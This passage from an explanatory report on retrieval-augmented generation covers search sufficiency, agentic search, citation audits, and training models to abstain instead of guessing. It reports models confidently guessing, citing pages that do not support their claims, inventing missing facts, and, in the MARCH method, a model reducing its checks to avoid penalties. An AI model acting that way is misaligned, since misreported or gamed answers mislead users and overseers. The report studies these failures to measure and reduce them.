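| | insufficient | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |

When the passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question, Gemini and Claude became much more likely to give a wrong answer, while GPT-4o mostly declined or answered correctly from what it had learned in training. Even with sufficient passages, Gemini and GPT-4o were wrong on more than one question in eight, so better search alone would not have eliminated all their errors.

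Models also declined to answer less often when they received passages of any kind. In a larger test, Claude declined 84% of questions without passages and 52% with them, and Gemini's rate fell from 100% to 19%. Some of the additional answers were correct, which is the purpose of RAG. Rashtchian and Juan report a more worrying result for Gemma, a smaller Google model, which answered 10% of questions wrongly without passages and 66% with insufficient ones. However, the first percentage covers all the questions, while the second covers only those for which the search had failed, and these may have been harder.

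Gemini 1.5 Pro detected insufficient passages fairly well, agreeing with the human labels on 93% of the 115 questions. But refusing to answer whenever the passages are insufficient would be too strict, because the leading models got 35% to 62% of such questions right on standard benchmarks. Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's estimate of its confidence to decide which questions it should answer. This raised the proportion of its answers that were correct by 2% to 10%.

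### Search that the model directs

A system can also respond to insufficient passages by searching again. In agentic search, the language model writes its own queries, reads the results and decides whether to search further, open a document or answer. This suits questions where the model needs one fact before it can search for the next. Rashtchian and Juan (2026), in *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG*, give the example of finding which of the two most-watched television finales ran longer, and by how much. An initial search identifies the finales as those of *M\*A\*S\*H* and *Cheers* but doesn't find their running times. Google's system checks whether the passages are sufficient, notes that the running times are missing and searches for them. It can then calculate that the *M\*A\*S\*H* finale, at 150 minutes, ran 52 minutes longer than the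 98-minute *Cheers* finale.

Google reports that this system was up to 34% more accurate than standard RAG. It answered 90.1% of 824 such questions correctly even when it had to choose among four collections, three of them irrelevant. A judge model graded the answers. Google also reports that searching four collections took about as long as searching one, but it does not say how much slower the system is than standard RAG.

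Microsoft has reported both benefits and drawbacks of its own system. In *AgenticRAG*, Suresh, Mak and colleagues (2026) gave models tools to search the collection, find words within a document and read up to 1,800 lines at a time. A fourth tool condenses the conversation when it gets too long. Reading whole sections lets the model recover headings and conditions that were separated from a passage when the document was split.

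On BRIGHT, a set of difficult questions from online forums, Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked a correct document first 49.6% of the time with these tools, compared with 8.4% for a single query to the same search engine. That engine trades accuracy for speed, so the best embedding model, at 27.8%, may be a fairer comparison. BM25 reached 11.4%. On 150 questions about company filings that average about 140 pages, GPT-5-mini answered 92% correctly with the tools and 94% when given the right page. Traditional RAG reached 24%.

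The agentic system used 52,300 tokens per question on BRIGHT, 2.6 times as many as a single search, and 114,800 on the company filings, 7.8 times as many. Because it succeeded much more often, it used fewer tokens per correct document on BRIGHT, about 105,000 compared with 243,000 for the single search. A better single search would narrow or reverse that advantage. Users also wait longer when each search depends on the previous one, although *SoK* (2026), a survey of agentic RAG, notes that running independent searches at the same time can reduce the delay.

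The results are less favourable when the model can search again but cannot open documents. Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues (2026) compared such an agent with a fixed pipeline that rewrites every question and reranks the results, in *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* They scored each ranking from 0 to 100, with more credit for relevant passages near the top. The agent was better at rewriting questions, averaging 55.6 to the pipeline's 52.8. In a separate test of selecting passages, the reranking pipeline scored 49.5 and the agent 43.9. The agent repeated its search in only 10% of cases, and on average 53% of the passages it got back were ones it had already retrieved.

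An agent can also fail to search at all. Ferrazzi and colleagues gave their agent claims to check against Wikipedia, and it ran a search for only 49% of them, whereas a standard pipeline searches every time. An agent that skips the search answers from what the model learned in training, even if the collection holds a current and correct source.

Searching again does not help if the collection lacks the answer, so developers also limit the number of rounds. Suresh and colleagues allow 15, and their models made fewer than five tool calls on average. A model that reaches the limit must answer with whatever it has found.

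## Writing the answer from the passages and citing them

After the search, the program builds a prompt from the user's question, the passages and usually an instruction to answer only from those passages. The model processes that instruction as more text, so the instruction doesn't remove the influence of what the model learned in training. In the pharmacist's example, the current label in the prompt makes "50" more likely as the next token, while training makes "100" more likely. The pharmacist gets the right dose only if the label has the stronger influence.

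### When the passages contradict the training

*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes research that looked for this competition in the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Some heads seemed to promote the answer in the prompt and others the answer from training. In later experiments, a head could switch roles when the conflict changed slightly, so adjusting a single head does not reliably make a model follow its passages.

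Instructions have a clearer effect. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, asked five models 450 questions, mostly about creative works, and supplied a sentence with a wrong answer to each. One sentence named David Nutter as the director of a film that Gus Trikonis directed. In a second version, the models first answered without the sentence, then received it as a new source that disagreed. In a third test, with 100 questions, the models were told either to use only the document or to use their own knowledge. The table shows how often each model adopted the wrong answer.

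| Model | Sentence alone | After giving its own answer | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 100% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 100% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 100% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 100% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 100% | 70.8% |

Models that had already given an answer were less likely to adopt the false one, especially on well-known subjects. Claude switched to the false answer for 95% of questions on the most obscure subjects and 72% of those on the most famous. The last two columns appear to leave out responses that matched neither answer. Judging by the study's more detailed figures, these made up about half of Gemini's responses in the last column.

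The test favoured the document, because the document was a single confident sentence and the models often didn't know the right answer. Without it, they answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly. Still, the result suggests that an instruction to use only the document works even when the document is wrong. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) reports similar behaviour in medicine, where models largely followed altered evidence even when it violated safety constraints. Leading commercial models followed it about as much as small open ones.

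Longer material is harder to follow. In *Counterfactual Benchmarking and Training for Factuality Consistency and Order-Robust Grounded Reasoning* (2026), Chu, Liu and colleagues gave 14 models three documents for each question: a table, a text and a set of linked facts, about 8,300 tokens in all. They had changed one entry in each document. For example, the table might list London as the capital of France, and the text might place London in the USA. The model had to follow the altered facts from one document to the next.

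GPT-5 gave the expected answer 77% of the time, but its reasoning scored 53% for agreement with the altered facts. All 14 models scored lower on reasoning than on answers. In one case, DeepSeek-V4-Flash took a wrong intermediate step and still reached the expected answer. Grok-4.3's reasoning score ranged from 31% to 41% depending on which document came first. Some of these errors probably come from losing track of long material rather than from relying on memorized facts.

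Models sometimes treat a source document as unreliable. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet reported a document's claim as written 67% of the time when the document was in an official style and the claim conflicted with what the model had learned. When Claude was prompted to reason step by step, the figure fell to 10%, and it often treated the source as a parody or a thought experiment. It also treated correct but surprising claims with suspicion. This study and Jeripity Venkata's used different tasks and claims, so neither gives a general rate.

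Supplied text may also be least likely to change a model's answer when the facts change over time. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that supplied text had the least influence on answers about changing or disputed facts. These are among the facts for which operators most need a search. Jeripity Venkata found no link between a model's resistance to supplied text and how often editors had revised the subject's database entry, but the test questions were mostly about facts that stay the same.

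A strong association can override the wording of the user's question. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking whether Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein is the physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity". A model may pick Einstein. On 2,925 such questions about similar scientists, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% across eight model configurations. Many models that chose wrongly could state the deciding fact correctly when asked about it separately.

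Hu and colleagues argue that a model gives the wrong answer when a misleading association is much more common in its training text than the correct one. Their proof assumes much of this conclusion, because it takes for granted that the prompt does not shift the balance between the two answers. Their tests also included no retrieved passages, so they show how strong learned associations can be but not how often they override retrieved text.

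A model can fill gaps in the passages with what it learned in training, even when the passages don't contradict that training. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) tested models on the same questions with sufficient and insufficient passages, and found that they answered when they should have declined more often than the reverse. In *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026), GPT-5.5 was good at picking out the relevant documents but typically wrote the details from memory. It scored 0.42 out of 1 on an automatic measure of how well the cited documents supported its answers, while the researchers' own pipeline, which corrects poor retrieval and citations, scored 0.76. But GPT-5.5 did better on the competition's official measures, so many of its unsupported details may have been right, although a reader cannot confirm them in the cited documents.

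### Training for grounding

Developers can also train a model to stay within its passages by using examples of well-grounded answers. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* found that the balance between examples that answer and examples that abstain affects the result. Developers can also use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Scoring is the difficult part because paying experts to check every claim is expensive.

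*MARCH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this expense by having the model check itself in three roles. As the Solver, it answers a question from a set of documents. As the Proposer, it turns each important number in that answer into a question. As the Checker, it answers those questions from the documents without seeing the Solver's answer, because a checker that sees the answer tends to agree with it.

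Suppose the Solver writes that the maximum dose in severe kidney disease is 75 mg. The Proposer asks for the maximum daily dose in milligrams for these patients, and the Checker finds 50 in the label. If *aᵢ* is the Solver's number for question *i* and *cᵢ* is the Checker's, the reward is

R = 0 if *aᵢ* = *cᵢ* for every *i*, and R = −1 otherwise.

One mismatch therefore carries the same penalty as ten. To reduce chance errors, the Checker answers several times and the program uses the most common result. Training then adjusts the model on both the Solver's and the Checker's text. This training needs no reference answers.

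Li and colleagues applied this method to Llama-3.1-8B and tested the model on FACTS Grounding, a benchmark that measures whether answers stay within a supplied document. The model's score rose from 57.09% to 85.23% after training on biomedical questions and to 80.12% after training on general ones. Qwen3-8B, a newer model of similar size, improved less, from about 52% to 64% with either set of questions.

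The reported scores are probably somewhat too high. Li and colleagues saved the model every 20 training steps and reported the version with the best average on the test benchmarks themselves. A single judge model graded eight answers to each question and the majority verdict counted, so a question could pass even if some of its answers were unsupported. In a separate comparison of training settings, the 80.12% score came from a run that trained only the Solver. Training the Solver and Checker together gave 76.63% on the general questions and 81.51% on the biomedical ones.

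The reward also covers only numbers, so an invented remark about taking the drug with food would not be penalized in training. If the Solver and the Checker misread a table in the same way, their numbers match and the error earns full reward. A model can also avoid penalties by giving the Checker less to check, and the Proposer did ask fewer questions as training went on. Requiring a minimum number of questions, such as three, largely stopped the decline. Even with a score of 85.23%, about one response in seven failed the benchmark.

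Training on altered documents can raise scores too. Chu and colleagues' method raised Qwen3-8B's score on their test from 49% to 91%. Two existing methods trained on the same questions reached 88%, so most of the gain probably came from training on that type of question.

### Ways to produce citations

A model that follows its passages still has to show the reader which passage supports each statement. Most simply, the model writes the citation as part of the answer, but it can invent a title or web address if it writes one from memory. Developers can reduce this risk by numbering the passages and having the model write only the number. A program then replaces the number with the stored title and link, and rejects any number not on the list.

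A program can also add citations after the model has finished. It compares each sentence with the passages, often by embedding similarity, and cites the closest match. The cited passage always exists, but it may not support the sentence. "The maximum is 75 mg" is very similar to "do not exceed 50 mg daily", so the program may cite a drug label that contradicts the stated dose. It may also attach a source to a statement that the model wrote from memory, which makes the statement look researched.

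In the third arrangement, the system ties each statement to an exact stretch of text. Anthropic's Citations API, a service for developers, returns the character positions of the source text that a statement relies on, according to *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) by Onweller, Lumer and colleagues. The program can copy the excerpt directly from the document, so the model cannot misquote it.

| Method | Invented source | Altered excerpt | Statement that the source does not support | Statement without a citation |
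|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes a title or link | possible | possible | possible | possible |
| Model writes a passage number | a program can block it | possible | possible | possible |
| Program matches passages afterwards | prevented | possible if the model wrote the quotation | possible | possible if no passage is close enough |
| System returns the exact text | prevented | prevented | possible | possible |

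A system that can cite only real, correctly labelled passages has no reference failures, but it can still have content failures, because a statement can go beyond the excerpt cited for it. Exact excerpts make such failures easier to find, because the reader can compare the statement with one sentence instead of a whole document.

None of these methods is best on every measure. Onweller and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison that found a consistent trade-off between how many statements receive a citation and how many citations are correct. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that research agents, which run many searches and write a long report, should link every key claim to specific evidence. It also recommends that the links record how the evidence bears on the claim, so readers can see when sources disagree.

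### Citation recall and precision

Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. Suppose the pharmacist's model writes four sentences, and the current label recommends a morning dose but doesn't mention meals:

| Statement | Citations | Fully supported? | Supporting citations |
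|---|---|---|---|
| The maximum in severe kidney disease is 50 mg a day. | current label, national kidney guideline | yes | 2 of 2 |
| The drug builds up because the kidneys clear it slowly. | current label, heart failure guideline | yes, by the label | 1 of 2 |
| Patients should take it in the morning with food. | current label | no, only "in the morning" | 0 of 1 |
| Doctors should recheck kidney function every three months. | none | no | none |

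Two of the four statements have full support, so recall is 2/4, or 50%. Three of the five citations support their statements, so precision is 3/5, or 60%. If the model kept only the two citations on the first statement, precision would rise to 100% but recall would fall to 25%, which is why researchers report both.

The scores also depend on the judging rules. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which describes a training method for research agents, the judge model counts a citation as relevant if it supports some of the statement's key points. The label would then count for the third sentence, raising precision to 4/5, or 80%. The judge also doesn't require citations for introductory phrases or for summaries of claims already cited. Neither measure tests whether a claim is true, so an answer of 100 mg that cites the old label scores 100% on both.

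### Audits of research agents

Onweller and colleagues audited citations on the open web. They had 14 models write reports on 130 research questions, using an agent with web search. A program split each report into sentences and paired them with their citations. If a citation came at the end of a passage, the program applied it to all the uncited sentences before it. The program then fetched each cited page to check whether the link opened. A judge model decided whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence and whether it supported the specific facts. A fact that was missing from the page or uncertain counted as a failure.

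| Model | Link opens | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |

Links from every commercial model nearly always opened and usually led to a page on the right topic, but the page often didn't support the facts it was cited for. Fan and colleagues' results for GPT-5.2 show the same pattern, with reference failures less common than content failures. The three open models produced a cited report only 17% to 40% of the time.

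Onweller and colleagues then varied how many tool calls, such as searches, two of the models could make. The table gives the share of citations whose page supported the facts:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The fall averages 42 percentage points, while scores for links and relevance stayed above 92%. Onweller and colleagues attribute the fall to information overload, since a model with more pages to combine is more likely to credit a fact to the wrong page. Suresh and colleagues found that agentic search, in which a model searches repeatedly, helps it find the right document. Even then, the model can still cite that document for something it doesn't contain.

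The scoring method may explain part of the fall. If longer searches led to longer reports with more sentences before each citation, the program would have checked each citation against more sentences it was never meant to support. Some of the samples also look small. The 78.6% figure could come from as few as 14 citations, 11 of them correct, and the reported success rates, such as 83.3% and 16.7%, are possible with 30 questions per model but not with 130.

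The judge model is another source of error. Onweller and colleagues adjusted it after reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand, but *Task Matters* (2025) warns that what a judge model learned in training can bias its decisions. The judge might accept a true statement that isn't on the cited page, or reject a false one that is.

Other audits report different rates. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, 2025) found citation accuracy between 40% and 80% across AI search engines and research agents. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that accuracy on DeepResearch Bench ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On DRACO, a set of 100 tasks drawn from real use of Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality.

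Onweller and colleagues took some of their questions from DeepResearch Bench and still found much lower accuracy, so difficulty alone does not explain these differences. They tested different systems, and their results also depend on how they paired sentences with citations and how strictly they judged support. A vendor's claim of 94% citation accuracy therefore means little unless the vendor also gives its rules for pairing and judging.

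## Declining to answer when the model does not know

When the search finds nothing that settles a question, a model can decline to answer, but many models guess instead. Kalai and colleagues, from OpenAI and the Georgia Institute of Technology, argue that models guess because training on text alone leads them to make up rarely mentioned facts, and the tests developers use to improve and compare models then reward guessing.

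### Errors from training on text

The first part of the argument compares writing a statement with judging one. Imagine a test in which half the statements come from error-free training text and half are false ones picked at random. A language model can take this test because it gives every statement a probability. It accepts a statement if the probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements, and otherwise rejects it. Kalai and colleagues prove that

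error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − |V|/|E| − δ.

|V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives the statements it accepts and the share of real text that those statements make up.

The model writes each false statement it accepts with a probability above 1/|E|. Each one makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, which explains the factor of two. If the model rejects true statements, it gives them too little probability. In a calibrated model, the missing probability has to go to other unlikely statements, and nearly all of those are false.

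If the training text never mentions a person's birthday, the model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the right one. It misjudges all the true statements and none of the false ones, which gives an error rate of 1/2. With δ at zero, the formula then puts the error rate in writing at 1 − 1/364 or more, which is 99.7%. The actual rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

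Kalai and colleagues estimate how common such gaps are with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The chance that the next item sampled is new roughly equals the share of items so far that have appeared exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear once, about 20% of further birthday mentions would be for people whose birthdays the text never gave. A calibrated model writes about such people as often as real text does, and nearly all its dates for them are wrong. It should therefore hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthdays.

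That figure holds only for very large amounts of text. The exact theorem subtracts several corrections, including (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples. In the birthday example, the minimum error rate is about 18% for 100 million examples but only 8% for a million. The theorem sets no minimum error rate for facts that appear many times, such as national capitals, and models do rarely get those wrong.

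Invented book and article references fit this account less well. Most publications appear in several places, so few should be one-off facts, yet models are known for making them up. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is a poor way to store a list of titles. They also name errors in the training text as a separate cause.

The argument applies to base models, which are trained only to match text. Hallucination is not inevitable, because a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and replies "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate.

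*Why Language Models Hallucinate* extends earlier work by Kalai and Vempala. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the earlier framework has no standard of truth beyond the training documents. A model trained on Wikipedia therefore counts as hallucinating whenever it writes a statement that is absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement is true. The newer version lets researchers define errors as they like, but it still assumes that the training text contains none.

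### How grading rewards guesses

Further training could teach the model to say "I don't know". But developers judge their methods largely by benchmark scores, and most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. Guessing someone's birthday therefore scores better on average than abstaining, because the guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gives some credit, but its rubric may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. A few newer benchmarks, such as AA-Omniscience, subtract points for wrong answers.

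OpenAI's results on SimpleQA's short factual questions show how much this matters. The last two columns give each model's score per 100 questions, first with no penalty for wrong answers and then with a one-point penalty for each.

| Model | Right | Declined | Wrong | No penalty | One-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 52% | 26% | 22 | −4 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 1% | 75% | 24 | −51 |

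On accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly better, as Kalai and colleagues note, even though it gives almost three times as many wrong answers.

They propose a penalty that depends on a confidence threshold, *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model with a probability *p* of being right can expect to score

*p* − (1 − *p*) · *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*).

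The expected score for answering is positive only when *p* is greater than the threshold *t*. At *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The 2025 preprint gives 2 by mistake.) A model that is 60% sure has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 if it answers, so it should abstain. Under right-or-wrong grading, the same answer has an expected score of +0.6, and the model should always guess.

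Penalties for wrong answers have a long history in school examinations, including earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state the penalty in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. Without this information, a model cannot adjust how confident it must be before it answers, and that threshold should be higher for a question about a drug dose than for one in a pub quiz. They also want to change the main benchmarks that developers already compete on, because a separate hallucination test has little influence by comparison.

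In the *Nature* version of *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on 4,326 SimpleQA questions. Each model answered each question twice, judged whether its answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. The table shows the results without a stated penalty, before and after adding this check. The last two columns are calculated from the scores in the article, so rounding could shift them by a point.

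| Model | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 1% → 30% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 7% → 44% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 4% → 49% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 33% → 46% | 30% → 20% |

The check removed between a third and two-thirds of the wrong answers but lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. When the questions included the penalty, the check improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero. The result at zero is less impressive because the models were instructed never to abstain there, so the researchers replaced the check with a prompt that picked the better of the two answers.

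Stating the penalty alone did not make the models cautious enough. They declined more often as the penalty rose, but without the check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, which is worse than declining every question.

### Objections to the argument

Kalai and colleagues argue that abstention still matters when a model can search for missing facts, because right-or-wrong grading rewards a guess whenever the search fails. Some questions also have no available answer, so accuracy cannot reach 100% however good the search becomes.

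Hu and colleagues challenge the idea that hallucinations come mainly from missing knowledge. Besides their questions about scientists, they wrote 500 about everyday choices, each containing the information needed to answer it. In a similar example, someone wants to visit a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, although the car has to be there. Error rates on the 500 questions ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek. A confidence threshold would prevent such errors only if the model's confidence were low, but a strong, misleading association could make it high.

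How much benchmarks influence developers is also less certain than the mathematics. The SimpleQA experiment shows that accuracy scores penalize a useful check, but not how often developers have rejected such a check for that reason. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though it scored below o4-mini on accuracy, so a lower score does not always stop developers from releasing a more cautious model.

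Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a model that performs well under open rubrics might still misjudge the stakes of an ordinary question. Their three categories also leave out hedged answers and give every error the same weight, so an invented meaning for an acronym counts as much as an invented weight limit for a lift.

### Training models to abstain

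The same incentives operate during training. In a common form of reinforcement learning, a program scores several answers to the same question, and training favours those that score above the average. *TruthRL* (2025) gives the example of one wrong answer and one abstention. Under a two-way reward, both score −1, so the model doesn't learn to prefer either. A three-way reward gives the abstention 0, which is above the average of −0.5, so training favours abstaining. In the paper's experiments, the two-way reward quickly drove abstention to nearly zero, while the three-way reward preserved it. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) credits Godin and colleagues with proposing a three-way reward in 2019.

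A three-way reward can also make a model abstain too much. *KARL* (2026) examined fixed rewards of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, which favor answering only when the chance of being right is above 50%. Early in training, abstention rose rapidly while accuracy fell, and the model did not recover. Much of the training signal for abstention came from questions on which every attempt was either wrong or an abstention. On those questions, abstaining always scores best, even if the model could have learned the answer with more practice. Once the model abstains on every attempt at a question, all the attempts score the same, so that question no longer provides a training signal. With a right-or-wrong reward, accuracy kept rising, but the model stopped abstaining.

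Another approach is to have the model state its confidence in each answer and reward it when that confidence is accurate. A standard penalty is (*q* − *y*)², where *q* is the stated confidence and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on one kind of question. If it states 90% confidence, its average penalty is 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33. If it states 60%, the average is 0.24, the lowest possible. An operator can then choose the confidence threshold for answering after training, such as 90% for drug doses and 50% for trivia. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani and colleagues, 2025) studies rewards for reasoning about uncertainty.

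Developers can also base the reward on retrieved evidence, as in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025). The model earns a higher reward for admitting uncertainty than for giving a wrong answer. A second term penalizes it for drifting too far from its original behaviour, which discourages it from abstaining on everything. The easiest way for the model to score well is then to keep the answers it is confident in and abstain on the rest.

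After this training, the accuracy of the answers that Qwen3-8B attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2% on PopQA, a set of factual questions, and from 49.4% to 60.9% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Overall accuracy fell by less than 15% of its original value. The original model rarely abstained. If it answered every question, these figures imply roughly the following changes:

| Questions | Right | Declined | Wrong |
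|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 22% → 19–22% | 0% → 45–53% | 78% → 28–33% |
| GPQA | 49% → 42–49% | 0% → 19–31% | 51% → 27–32% |

On PopQA, the model gave less than half as many wrong answers and lost at most about three right answers per 100 questions. The model is small and uncertain on many of the questions, so a stronger one would probably have fewer errors to remove.

Some methods need no retraining, including one Huang describes that computes the next token from three prompts: one without the source passages, one with them, and one that tells the model to abstain. The method gives the third prompt more weight when the model's predictions from the first two have low confidence, but high confidence does not show that the passages are correct.

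### Questions that have no answer

A model may also need to abstain because the question is faulty. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) give the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram. The answer depends on the dog's weight, which the owner has not stated. The benchmark combines 20 datasets, which together contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some lack essential details or rest on a false premise, and others ask about matters of opinion, things nobody knows or events after the model's training. Asking for the missing detail or pointing out the false premise counts as abstaining.

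The researchers tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025 and measured how often each abstained when it should have. Results ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Larger models were hardly better than small ones. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a small model can find it easier to recognize its limits. If it has learned no Māori, it can say so, whereas a model that has learned some has to judge whether it has learned enough to answer.

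Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, and found that training models to reason step by step made abstention worse, by 24% on average. The reasoning models often invented the missing information, or expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer. This happened even on mathematics and science questions that the researchers had made unanswerable by deleting necessary facts. Letting the models reason for longer generally lowered abstention further. In a separate test of models saved at successive stages of training, the final stage, which rewards verifiably correct answers, also reduced abstention, as one would expect from Kalai and colleagues' argument about incentives.

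The 24% figure comes from only two reasoning models, neither a leading commercial system. A smaller model graded the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time. A carefully written system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, made models abstain more often, but Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that it fixes the underlying weakness.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models carry internal signals of whether a problem is solvable but often fail to say when it isn't, which suggests that the difficulty lies partly in expressing uncertainty. Results from newer models also show that reasoning models can abstain. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of questions and Claude Opus 4.5 about 33%, while Gemini 3 Pro declined about 1%. All three are reasoning models, so the differences probably reflect how their developers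 trained them. However, SimpleQA questions do have answers, so these rates do not show whether the models would notice that a problem lacks the information needed to solve it.

### What abstention costs

Even a perfectly calibrated model that abstains will withhold some right answers. Suppose it receives 100 questions and has a 95% chance of being right on 40 of them, 60% on another 30 and 20% on the last 30. The table shows the average results of three policies, with scores for different penalties per wrong answer:

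| Policy | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right answers withheld | Score, no penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 62 | 38 | 0 | 0 | 62 | 24 | −52 |
| Answer above 50% | 56 | 14 | 30 | 6 | 56 | 42 | 14 |
| Answer above 75% | 38 | 2 | 60 | 24 | 38 | 36 | 32 |

Raising the threshold from 50% to 75% prevents 12 errors but withholds 18 more right answers. That is worthwhile for drug doses, where an error can injure a patient, but not for trivia. In the experiment with repeated answers, GPT-5 avoided about four wrong answers for each right one it lost, and Gemini 3 Pro avoided about two. The check also required two answers and a comparison for every question, which made it slower and more expensive than answering once.

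OpenAI's published guidelines rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but Kalai and colleagues call this ranking vague because it does not quantify the differences. Commercial pressure may favour guessing, because users notice a refusal immediately but may never discover that a confident answer was wrong. An operator who tracks complaints or how often people return could therefore see the drawbacks of abstaining more clearly than the benefits.

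A model can avoid some of these refusals by giving a less specific answer. A model that cannot give the exact date of Kalai's birthday might still be right that it is in autumn. Huang describes a method that scores the claims in a draft and makes the answer less specific where confidence is low, but warns that the resulting answer may not be informative. Telling the pharmacist that "the limit is lower in severe kidney disease" is safer than inventing a limit of 75 mg, but it is not enough information to fill the prescription.

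## Checking the draft before the user sees it

A model that answers can still write something its retrieved passages don't support, so many systems check the finished draft. The checker compares the draft with those passages, so it tests grounding rather than factuality.

### From claims to a verdict

Suppose the current drug label says, "In severe renal impairment, give no more than 50 mg a day, in the morning." The model writes, "The maximum is 75 mg a day, taken in the morning with food."

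The checker first splits the draft into claims about the dose, the time of day and the food. Each claim has to make sense alone. "The maximum is 75 mg" must become "The maximum in severe kidney disease is 75 mg a day", or the checker may compare it with the limit for healthy patients. The checker then looks for passages that provide evidence on each claim. A passage entails a claim if anyone who accepts the passage must also accept the claim. It may instead contradict the claim or leave it undecided.

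HallDetect, a system that Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, describe, turns these verdicts into numbers. A language model extracts the claims and has orders to copy them exactly, because it might otherwise correct an error without anyone noticing. The program divides the source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pieces, since one contradicting sentence is easy to miss in a long document. For every piece *k*, a small model estimates the probability that it entails (E) or contradicts (C) the claim *c*:

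score(*c*) = max P(E | *k*, *c*) − max P(C | *k*, *c*)

The program picks the most supportive piece and the most contradictory piece separately. With invented but plausible probabilities, the draft gets these scores:

| Claim | Best support | Best contradiction | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The maximum is 75 mg a day | 0.05 | 0.93 | −0.88 | contradicted |
| Patients take it in the morning | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.93 | entailed |
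| Patients take it with food | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.04 | label is silent |

To combine *n* claims, HallDetect calculates

hallucination score = 1 − (score₁ × score₂ × … × scoreₙ)^(1/*n*),

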